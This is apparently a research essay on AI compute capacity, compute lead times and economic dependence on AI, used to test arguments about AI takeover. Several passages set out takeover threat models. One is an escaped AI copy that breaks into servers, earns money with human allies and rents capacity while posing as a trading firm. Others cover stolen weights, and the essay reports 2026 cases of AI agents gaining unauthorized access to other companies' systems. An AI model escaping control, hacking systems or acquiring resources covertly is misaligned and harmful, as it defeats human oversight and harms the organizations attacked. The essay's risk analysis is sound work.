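| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 520 million | 21 million |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.7 billion | 69 million |

The context is the text a copy can use when it writes the next token. A copy with 8,000 tokens of context can answer a question about a short report. The top row is the most relevant to copies that work alone for hours.

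A separate benchmark supports the middle row. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro supported 57.5 agents per chip at 30 tokens a second. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents. Those chips account for roughly half of the 170 million copies in the table, so the two methods agree closely. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the models differ and the benchmark's agents spend part of their time waiting for tools.

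The GB200 and GB300 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but the other 60% would add proportionally fewer copies. In the same benchmark, Nvidia's older H200 supported only 1.4 agents per chip, although Artificial Analysis set up that test itself and Nvidia might have got more out of the chip. The fleet has also grown, and at the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity that Epoch AI reported, the world could probably run more than 60 million copies with 128,000 tokens of context by late 2026.

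Premise 5 holds that takeover arguments needing huge numbers of copies must assume an economy that relies heavily on AI. About 20 million H100-equivalents could exist without broad paid adoption. If they were as efficient as the GB200 and GB300, they could run about 36 million copies with the longest context or 430 million with the middle one. This makes premise 5 doubtful for models that need as little computing as Kimi K2.6, but the premise is more plausible for models that need ten or a hundred times as much.

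Kimi K2.6 is also less capable than the kind of system Karnofsky had in mind. Epoch AI rated it close to GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The table gives the number of copies of a useful but limited assistant. The first model that could do everything a skilled remote worker does might be much larger.

### Why a copy is not a worker

A copy generating 35 tokens a second writes about 26 words a second, while people read about four and type less than one. A copy can also run day and night. Aschenbrenner equated a person's thinking to about 100 tokens a minute. By that measure, one copy matches 21 people, and the 14 million copies in the top row of the table would match about 300 million.

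But the number of words a copy writes is a poor guide to how much work it does, because an agent may write thousands of words while pursuing a mistaken idea and then discard them. The number of tokens needed for a day's work is a better basis for comparison, though nobody knows it well. A copy needs eight hours to produce the 1 million output tokens that a Meta employee used in a day. The largest Apple allowance would buy 25 million a day, which could keep eight copies busy around the clock. With 128,000 tokens of context, the fleet's daily output would cover 43 million days' work at Meta's rate but only 1.7 million at Apple's. Both rates come from people who were still doing much of the job themselves, so an agent that replaced them might need more tokens.

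Adding copies also helps more with work that can be split up, such as searching a million files, than with work that can't, such as waiting for a week-long experiment to finish. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that identical copies should cooperate better than people, since a developer can teach one copy something and give the update to all the others. Commenters on the essay replied that identical copies would share blind spots. One pointed out that combining many runs of GPT-4 had produced only modest gains, far short of a much more intelligent model. That evidence is old, and agents have improved a great deal since, but the objection still applies to problems that need one very good idea.

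The copies' shared blind spots could make a takeover easier or harder. If one copy had a harmful goal, the others would probably have it too, so they would have less trouble agreeing on a plan than human conspirators do. But a developer who caught one copy in a test would also learn a lot about the rest.

### If the first systems are expensive to run

Karnofsky wrote before reasoning models existed, which can use large amounts of computing on one answer. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a task at its highest setting. Kidd argues that running hundreds of millions of copies would be much less plausible if the first human-level systems were that expensive.

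In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) writes that if a developer improves a model by having it use 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, researchers could study them and governments could see them demonstrated before they had much effect on society. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer copies and more expensive first systems if developers rely on inference scaling.

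Anthropic's spending shows how few copies there might be. Epoch AI puts the company's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or about $4.6 million an hour. Suppose a human expert costs $300 an hour and the first AI able to match one costs ten times as much. Anthropic's entire budget would then pay for about 1,500 copies running at once. Since they could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of about 6,400 full-time experts.

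That is far too few to rival humanity. But *Counting AGIs* estimates that between a thousand and tens of thousands of people are driving progress in AI, so even this small population of AIs could speed up AI research considerably.

The main reply to the objection is that high costs don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software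 engineering.

At those rates, a system that starts out 100 times too expensive to run in large numbers becomes affordable in two to three years. With no growth in spending, Anthropic's 6,400 experts would become between 160,000 and 640,000 after two years.

The trend may not hold as well for the most capable agents. Developers achieve part of the saving by training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that the small models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Prices can also fall because of competition, which doesn't increase the number of copies a chip can run.

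Ord describes another way the number of copies could recover. A developer can use compute-intensive reasoning during training, then train a new model to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched many possible continuations before choosing a move, and DeepMind trained the program's network to predict the results of that search. The improved network then guided the next round of searching. If the method worked as well for general reasoning, the developer would use most of the compute before release and could run many copies immediately.

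Inference costs therefore make it less likely that hundreds of millions of human-level copies will appear suddenly, but they probably delay that number by only a few years. The delay could still matter a great deal, because it would give companies and governments time to gain experience with these systems while there are few of them.

### Takeover arguments that need only a few copies

Other takeover arguments depend on an AI's ability instead of the number of copies. Karnofsky summarizes one from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI becomes far more capable than any person. It improves its own design, breaks into computers around the world and manipulates people. It could also invent weapons that defeat human armies, and it would plan well enough not to try anything people could detect in time. Such a system might need a lot of hardware, but it would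 not need many copies of itself.

Premise 5 doesn't affect this argument, or any other that needs only a few thousand copies. At the rate in Nvidia's benchmark, a single rack of 72 GB300s can run more than 4,000 coding agents. If a group that size were capable enough to design a biological weapon, for instance, weak demand for AI would offer no protection, because even a very small fleet would include at least one rack. Much more capable models would probably need more hardware per copy, but even a hundred racks would be a tiny part of the world's fleet.

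Karnofsky also describes a case that starts with few copies and ends with many. Suppose people are cautious and let human-level AI use only a small fraction of the world's chips. An escaped copy could break into a few servers, make money with help from human allies and rent more capacity, while appearing to be an ordinary trading firm. Quoting the researcher Carl Shulman, Karnofsky describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Karnofsky considers it in many ways more dangerous than a world full of AI systems, because the escaped copy would have little competition for server space.

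This scenario requires a large fleet, but the economy need not already use human-level AI. Companies could have built the chips for chatbots, coding assistants and advertising. If premise 4 is right, a fleet that large would still imply heavy reliance on AI, but on weaker systems than the one that escaped.

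## How fast the fleet can respond to a sudden jump in capability

A year or two ago, companies planned most of the AI capacity now coming online, based on the demand they expected then. If a much more capable model appears, its developer can't do much to speed up those deliveries. The world's fleet is growing by about 8% a month on the 2026 trend, but other companies have already reserved much of the new capacity. The developer therefore has to ration the model, by charging more or limiting how much each customer can use, until it finds more computing power. Building more can take years, but the developer can sometimes rent chips from another company within weeks, or get more work out of the chips it has.

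### Lead times for chips, buildings and power

How long a company waits for new capacity depends on how much it wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates the wait at each level of a developer's total investment in compute.

| What holds up the next expansion | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
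| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | Google Cloud asks for at most three days' notice |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | xAI built Colossus in only 122 days |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | A campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in two years |
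| Expanding an existing chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years | The main equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years |

According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. More processor factories would therefore not be enough on their own.

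From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. It expected longer lead times to slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether it earns money before deciding on the next, which takes longer when each expansion takes longer to build. OpenAI's compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

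The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. Spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Lenders also financed construction before they had seen the revenue, which the argument for a slowdown did not account for. The slowdown may still come at larger scales, where developers would need new chip factories. Lead times also matter more for a sudden jump than for steady growth, because companies will not have placed orders in advance for demand they did not expect.

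### The surge of early 2026

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI points out that a full year at that pace would mean about eightyfold growth. Better coding agents were probably the main cause, but The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) also mentions the company's public dispute with the Defense Department, so the quarter's growth somewhat overstates how quickly customers respond to capability alone.

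Anthropic first rationed use, tightening Claude's session limits at busy times in late March for both free and paying users. An Anthropic engineer expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have reached before, and advised them to run heavy background jobs at quieter hours. In April the company told Fortune (2026) that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It had also admitted to performance problems, which some users suspected were a hidden way of saving compute.

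A high price can also limit use of a new model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April at $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The company restricted access largely because of what the model could do, so a chip shortage was not the only reason for the limited release.

In May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the older of xAI's two large data centers in Memphis. The deal provided more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, within the month. On the day of the announcement, less than two months after tightening its usage limits, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for paying users of Claude Code and removed the peak-hour restrictions on individual Claude Code subscribers.

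New construction could not have helped so soon. Anthropic expected nearly a gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of 2026, and the first capacity from a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom in 2027.

Anthropic kept buying compute at short notice. In its amended filing, which Rijo quotes, it attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It says the short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts but does not say how much more. A premium of only 13% would account for the whole loss, because the same compute would have cost $4.4 billion under a longer contract. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even at the higher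 price, so the premium was affordable. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

### New chips or chips from other users

Colossus 1 added about a quarter to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. But if buyers worldwide acquire 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, every three or four days they will buy as much computing power as Colossus 1 holds. Anthropic had to look for computing power to rent because other companies had already claimed most of that output.

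The rental added nothing to the world's stock of chips. Colossus 1 holds H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*, and xAI had bought them for its own models. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, said training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX told its investors the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. So Anthropic mostly used spare chips and did not displace another paying user.

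The contract also covers part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was still installing chips in June. So some of the hardware was new, but SpaceX had ordered it before Anthropic needed it.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much this capacity contributed. Its compute bill rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, the May contract with SpaceX cost $3.75 billion a quarter, slightly more than half of the increase. Most of the rest presumably went to other short-term rentals and new capacity from Amazon, Google and others. Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. If that makes it short-term, it accounts for three quarters of the $5.0 billion in the filing.

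Anthropic's share of the added chips was probably smaller than its share of the added spending. If it received only Colossus 1, it was paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice the rental price of an H100 that summer. Colossus 2 would have had to provide another 385,000 H100-equivalents to bring the price down to $2.50 an hour.

Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years for computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, a series of deals between the two companies had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

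### Could one company outbid everyone else?

*Counting AGIs* bases its estimates mostly on one developer's hardware because it expects competition and national security rules to keep that developer from using other companies' chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company with human-level AI could soon be using most of the world's chips.

Suppose Company A's AI can replace a highly skilled person in any remote job, including running a startup, and Company C is a cloud provider. Company A can make more money from an hour of computing than any other customer, so it outbids them all for C's chips. It spends the profit on renting more chips from C and other providers until it has most of the world's capacity. A second company with equally good AI would push up the price, but C's chips would still run human-level AI whichever company won.

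One commenter replied that A could earn money only as fast as its customers spent it, and that C could not rent out chips it had already promised to others. A would therefore get only a small fraction of the world's compute in the first round of buying, though even that could greatly increase the number of copies. One of the essay's writers also expected long-term contracts to tie up some capacity. Byrnes accepted that A might lack capital and contracts at first, but expected this to last only a few months.

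Anthropic's experience in 2026 counts against the idea that competitors would refuse to share hardware, though it is a small-scale test because Anthropic's models were well short of what Byrnes had in mind. SpaceX rented Anthropic a data center even though Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic while competing with it. But SpaceX gave up chips it wasn't using, which is much easier than giving up chips in profitable use. Forlini notes Anthropic's warning that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first.

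Rented chips can often move to a better model before a long contract ends, because the company that holds the contract can rent them on to someone who will pay more. Microsoft already does this with capacity from smaller cloud companies. The contract then affects only who makes the extra profit. This flexibility matters because, if every contract lasted five years and the end dates were evenly spread, only a fifth of the world's rented capacity would come up for renewal each year.

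Slow growth in customer spending is a stronger obstacle. Anthropic's customers more than tripled their spending in a quarter, which is faster than the commenter's reply suggests. But renting the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would cost about $350 billion a year at $2.50 an hour, and much more once bidding raised the price. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $65 billion in August 2026. If it had kept growing as it did in the first quarter, it would have passed $350 billion that autumn. A shortage of chips explains part of the gap, and a company with human-level AI could sell far more than help with programming. Even so, Anthropic's case suggests a company would need several more quarters of such growth before it could outbid everyone else.

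Capital was Anthropic's smallest constraint. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, enough to rent that whole 2025 fleet for five months at $2.50 an hour. Lenders had already put up nearly $50 billion for its data centers and chips. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for leading developers the same way through 2028. But most of that money pays for hardware that takes a year or more to arrive.

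Byrnes is therefore probably right that much of the existing fleet would end up running human-level AI, but a few months looks too short if the company has to pay for the chips from sales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Taking over all the rest would multiply their capacity five- to sevenfold, and a year or two seems a more reasonable guess for how long that would take.

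### More copies from the same chips

A developer can also run more copies without obtaining more chips, most simply by moving its own chips from research to serving customers. Only about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, so moving everything else would have nearly quadrupled customer capacity. Anthropic rationed its customers instead, presumably because it needed the research to stay ahead. A company with a far more valuable model could decide to move its chips, which would take days or weeks.

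Better software can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's idealized model, a GB200 rack starts reading the next batch of requests while it is still writing answers to the current one. With 869 requests of 8,000 tokens, this overlap cuts the time per batch from about 2,170 milliseconds to about 1,300, so the rack produces about 1.7 times as many tokens per second.

Operators commonly use this technique already, so they can't gain from it a second time. Epoch AI's comparison with benchmarks suggests that even perfect software could increase a rack's output by at most about 60% for the same model and kind of request.

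Larger gains require changing the model. Kimi K2.6, for example, stores a compressed record of the text it has read. This roughly quadruples one part of the arithmetic but greatly reduces the data the chips have to move. Moving data is usually what limits how fast a model writes. A model's design matters especially for agents that work with long documents. According to Epoch AI, the wait for the first word of an answer grows with the square of the request's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Opus 5. If a request were ten times as long, the wait would therefore be about 100 times as long with GPT-5.6 and a little over 10 times as long with Claude Opus 5.

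These changes take months because the developer has to train a new model, but they can outpace construction. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* puts the price of these successors to Mythos Preview at around half the original's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the price of output had fallen to $40 per million tokens by November, less than a third of the April price. If costs fell as much as the price, the same budget could run three times as many copies of a better model. Some of the price cut may instead reflect newer chips or stronger competition.

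Efficiency gains and new chips multiply each other's effect on how many copies of an AI a developer can run. The cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling fivefold to tenfold a year. Removing the 30% a year that comes from more cost-effective chips leaves roughly a fourfold to eightfold gain from better models and software. If a developer's fleet also triples each year, the number of copies it can run at that level grows 12-fold to 24-fold. A tenfold increase then takes nine to eleven months, compared with just over two years from new chips alone. This assumes that gains measured on benchmarks carry over to AI that works on its own for long periods, which is uncertain.

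### How long the delay lasts, and what it prevents

For a developer that keeps control of its model and pays for its hardware, the delay probably lasts several months to two years. During that time, the developer can run far fewer copies than the world's chips could support. The delay is longest if each copy needs a lot of computing, and it could almost disappear if each copy needs little and the developer already has a large research fleet.

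The delay offers much less protection if the developer loses control of the model. Byrnes pointed out that an AI could escape, or someone could steal or leak its weights, and then anyone with suitable hardware could run it without waiting for the developer to sign a lease. Even a war that stopped chip production would not prevent this, because existing chips would keep working. Some practical obstacles would remain. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 needs at least seven H100s just to hold its weights, and Anthropic spent years on software that distributes its work across several makers' chips. But many companies and governments have the hardware, and a thief would not need to use every kind of chip.

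Lead times also don't shrink the fleet that companies have already built for weaker models. The more successful those models are, the more chips a stronger model can run on when it arrives, although the customers who paid for those chips would have no experience with the new model.

Byrnes doubted the delay would change much. A developer might spend it on research, sales and meetings with governments, and he thought even millions of well-controlled AIs would struggle to make the world safe from uncontrolled ones. That may be too pessimistic about smaller steps, since a few months would be enough to test the model for dangerous behavior, improve the security around its weights and fix software flaws it could exploit. The developer would have to start that work while the model was still scarce and customers also wanted every chip it had.

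## Whether a large fleet implies an economy that depends on AI

Premise 4 is that large fleets exist mainly in worlds where AI is deeply embedded in the economy. Late 2026 fits this premise poorly. The world's chips could probably run more than 60 million long-context copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, yet AI revenue was less than 0.2% of world output. Whether this refutes the premise depends on what "embedded" and "large" mean.

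### What embedding measures

Embedding means reliance on AI for work that people could not quickly do without it. To make this exact, suppose every AI model stopped without warning for a week. Let Y be the output the economy would normally have produced that week, and L the output it lost, leaving out work that people merely postponed and finished later. Embedding is then

E = L/Y.

The proportional loss may be worst if the outage lasts a few months. Companies can postpone much of a week's work, and over several years they could hire and train people to do the work instead.

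Revenue is a loose guide to how much an economy depends on AI, because customers also pay for services they could easily do without. The number of users is an even looser guide. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers, cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three quarters of knowledge workers already used language models at work, but that figure does not separate occasional users from heavy ones.

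Capital spending can mislead too, because an economy can depend on building data centers without depending on what they produce. In October 2026, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought the AI boom was offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If investors stopped paying for new data centers, builders and chipmakers would lose income, but the installed chips would keep answering requests. Embedding is about the opposite case, in which the models stop and construction continues.

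L can't be measured directly, because nobody can switch off the world's AI. The easiest substitute is AI revenue as a share of output. Another is the share of tasks that AI does with no fallback, meaning that no person or older software could take over within a week. *Generative AI at work* studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies, which they could paste, edit or ignore. A company that uses AI this way keeps a trained person in every chat. If it dismissed the agents and let the model answer customers directly, its AI bill might hardly change, but it would have no fallback.

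The third measure is the cost of a week without AI. Outages provide some evidence, though most have been short or affected only one product.

### What outages have shown

Italy abruptly banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes how researchers in the United States and Singapore compared the stock market values of Italian firms in different industries during the ban. They concluded that the ban hurt firms' productivity and affected investors' behavior. But share prices reflect the losses investors expect, which may differ from the output firms lose. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, so few firms could have abandoned their earlier ways of working. The researchers probably detected the effect of losing a useful new tool rather than an inability to work without it.

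On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down for thousands of users at once (Miller 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*). Simultaneous failures matter because many companies use one model as the fallback for another. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT, for example, would work in most outages but possibly not in this one. The number of affected users is a poor measure of the harm, since many of them could have waited.

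*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examined Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. People who post about an outage are probably those who missed the service most, so their comments can't show how common such reliance is. The diary study cites research associating heavier reliance on language models with less mental effort and less confidence in one's own judgment. If this effect is real and lasting, a company's employees could become less able to take over from AI, even if none of them leave.

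This evidence shows that some people and firms rely on AI, but it does not put a price on a week without it.

### AI revenue as a share of world output

Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives world output as $123.6 trillion, an IMF projection from October 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Nolan and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The first row below adds revenue from the three previous quarters. OpenAI's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 is calculated from its later growth rate.

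| Measure | Dollars a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue in the year to September 2026 | $62 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third-quarter revenue times four | $108 billion | 0.09% |
| Whole generative AI market, run rate in August 2026 | nearly $200 billion | 0.16% |
| Capital spending on AI in 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | 0.8% |

The market figure comes from Exponential View, which You and Bye cite. If the projection of world output is wrong by 10%, the market's share is still between 0.15% and 0.18%. Using capital spending instead of revenue to measure how embedded AI is in the economy would give a figure five times as high.

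A small share of spending can still hide a large dependence. Electricity costs most businesses only a small part of their revenue, but few could work for a week without it. To allow for this, let R be AI revenue and k the output lost for each dollar of AI that customers suddenly can't buy. Then

E = k × R/Y,

with R and Y measured over the same week. At $200 billion a year, customers spend about $3.8 billion a week on AI, while the world produces about $2.4 trillion. If each missing dollar of AI cost the economy $10 of output, a week without AI would cost $38 billion, or 1.6% of that week's output.

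If "deeply embedded" means that the economy would lose at least 10% of its output, k would have to be about 60 in late 2026. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but a loss that large would be a severe shock. Free users raise k because they add to the possible loss but not to revenue, while human fallbacks and postponed work lower it. A value of 60 for the whole economy seems far too high, given that office workers on Anthropic's company accounts spend less than $75 a month on average, although some software companies may already be that dependent.

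### How large a fleet has to be

If "large" means tens of millions of copies, premise 4 is already false. A defender could reply that late 2026 is a brief exception and that the economy's dependence on AI will catch up. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. If the two leading developers' revenue tripled every year, it would pass 2% of world output in three years. But Forlini reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. The number of copies could easily grow faster than customers' reliance on them.

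The number of copies is a poor way to define "large", because the cost of running a copy at a given level of capability falls so quickly. If that cost falls fivefold, the same spending runs 300 million copies instead of 60 million, without anyone relying on AI more. The number also depends on the model. Epoch AI estimated in October that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

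Defining "large" by what customers pay avoids this problem. If k is 10, a week without AI reduces output by 10% once AI revenue reaches 1% of world output. That revenue would be about $1.2 trillion a year, six times the market of August 2026. Flat capital spending of $1 trillion a year needs about $2 trillion of revenue, which is above this threshold. If k is 3, revenue would have to exceed $4 trillion. Nobody has measured k, so the threshold could be several times too high or too low.

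### Fleets that might exist without embedding

Investors can pay for a fleet before customers need it. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments are about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and reportedly has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. This is a counterexample to premise 4, but a temporary one, because after a few years either customers' spending catches up or the developer runs out of money. If the developer runs out of money, the chips remain, and whoever buys them cheaply can run them in an economy that never came to depend on AI.

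A fleet that serves a single industry makes that industry dependent on AI, but the rest of the economy may depend on it very little. If Meta's recommender systems stopped for a week, Instagram could show posts in order of date, and advertisers would lose some sales. Losing the AI used for programming could affect more of the economy, because every other industry uses software. Most existing programs would keep running without new code, but engineers who relied on AI might be slow to repair a serious security flaw. Few industries, however, could afford a very large fleet on their own. Spending 1% of world output on AI would take about six times Meta's yearly advertising revenue.

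A government can pay for a fleet through taxes even if no company wants to use it. One percent of American output is about $318 billion a year, roughly a third of what the world was spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. A large country could therefore build a very big fleet if it gave AI the priority that governments usually reserve for defense. Output would then be a misleading measure of dependence. An army that could no longer plan operations without AI would depend deeply on it, even if a week without AI cost the country almost nothing in lost sales. The share of tasks without a human fallback would be a better measure in this case.

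A fleet that mainly automates AI research is the clearest counterexample. AI 2027 projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Measured by thinking time alone, they would equal 50 million people working without a break. The company would depend on them heavily, but it might employ only a few thousand people, and the rest of the economy could carry on as before. But like a fleet funded by investors hoping for future sales, a research fleet can't last unless its work leads to products that customers buy.

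Finally, a new model released suddenly could run on a fleet that companies built for earlier models. On the day of release, no company's work would depend on the new model. Customers might depend heavily on the earlier models, but they could keep using them if the developer left enough chips to run them. Premise 4 can therefore be true of AI in general without being true of the model that people have reason to fear.

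### Large fleets and early takeover attempts

A takeover attempt needs access to only one developer's chips. So even if premise 4 is right about the world as a whole, and most worlds with large fleets are deeply embedded, it doesn't follow that an attempt would most likely happen in an embedded world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. That would have been enough to run about 3 million long-context copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, assuming the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

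This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 possible worlds, each at the moment when a model capable of attempting a takeover first exists. Of the 500 worlds with large fleets, 400 are embedded. The other 500 have small fleets and are not embedded. Every world has a 10% chance of an early attempt, so the example leaves aside whether embedding affects that chance.

| Kind of world | Number of worlds | Attempts if one developer's chips are enough | Attempts if only a large world fleet is enough |
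|---|---|---|---|
| Large fleet, embedded | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Large fleet, not embedded | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Small fleet, not embedded | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The probability that a world is embedded, given that it has a large fleet, is

P(embedded | large fleet) = 400/500 = 80%.

If one developer's chips are enough, the probability that it is embedded, given that an early attempt happens, is

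P(embedded | attempt) = 40/100 = 40%.

AI is embedded in the economy in most worlds with a large fleet, but in only a minority of worlds with an early takeover attempt. The two probabilities of embedding are equal only in the last column, which assumes that an attempt is impossible without a large fleet. Premise 5 therefore applies only to takeover arguments that make that assumption.

The result depends on how often such a capable model appears in a small-fleet world. This may be rare because training the model may take so many chips. If there were only 100 small-fleet worlds instead of 500, there would be 60 attempts, two thirds of them in embedded worlds. With these numbers, embedded worlds account for most attempts only if there are fewer than 300 small-fleet worlds. The fleet of late 2026 would count as small by the 1% standard, yet its chips can already train very capable models, which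 is a reason to expect many small-fleet worlds. However, no one knows how much more computing a model would need to attempt a takeover.

### The version of premise 4 that survives

Premise 4 is defensible as a claim about lasting commercial spending. If companies and households have spent more than about 1% of world output on AI each year for several years, their economy probably depends on it deeply. Counting only what customers pay excludes fleets that investors or governments support, and requiring several years of spending gives firms time to reorganize their work around AI and lose the ability to fall back on human workers. The claim is about dependence on AI as a whole, not on the newest model. AI revenue would have to grow about sixfold from its August 2026 level, and stay that high, before anyone could infer deep dependence from the size of the fleet.

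## How economic embedding could make takeover harder

In the example of 1,000 worlds, each world had the same 10% chance of an early takeover attempt, whether or not its economy depended on AI. Years of heavy use might lower that chance, or make an attempt more likely to fail. People would have seen many AI faults by then, and defenders would have AI tools of their own. Several companies' models would be running at the same time, and all of them might still need people to keep the power on.

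### Learning from wide use

Wide use exposes rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of requests, the chance that it does so at least once in n requests is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million requests. A developer that runs 100,000 tests before release has about a 1% chance of triggering it. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users sent one request, they would trigger it about 100 times in a week. While models are weak, most such faults do little damage, and the developer can fix them before it builds a stronger model.

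Wide use also creates pressure to fix problems. Customers can switch to a competitor, and an insurer can refuse to cover a hospital that lets an unreliable model order drugs. Courts can award damages, and regulators can demand changes.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that society can adapt in this way. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the process into four stages: developers improve AI's capabilities, companies turn these into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society has many chances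 to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the AI system.

Events in 2026 support only part of this account. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety. Developers evidently do respond to faults, even when that means slowing their own work.

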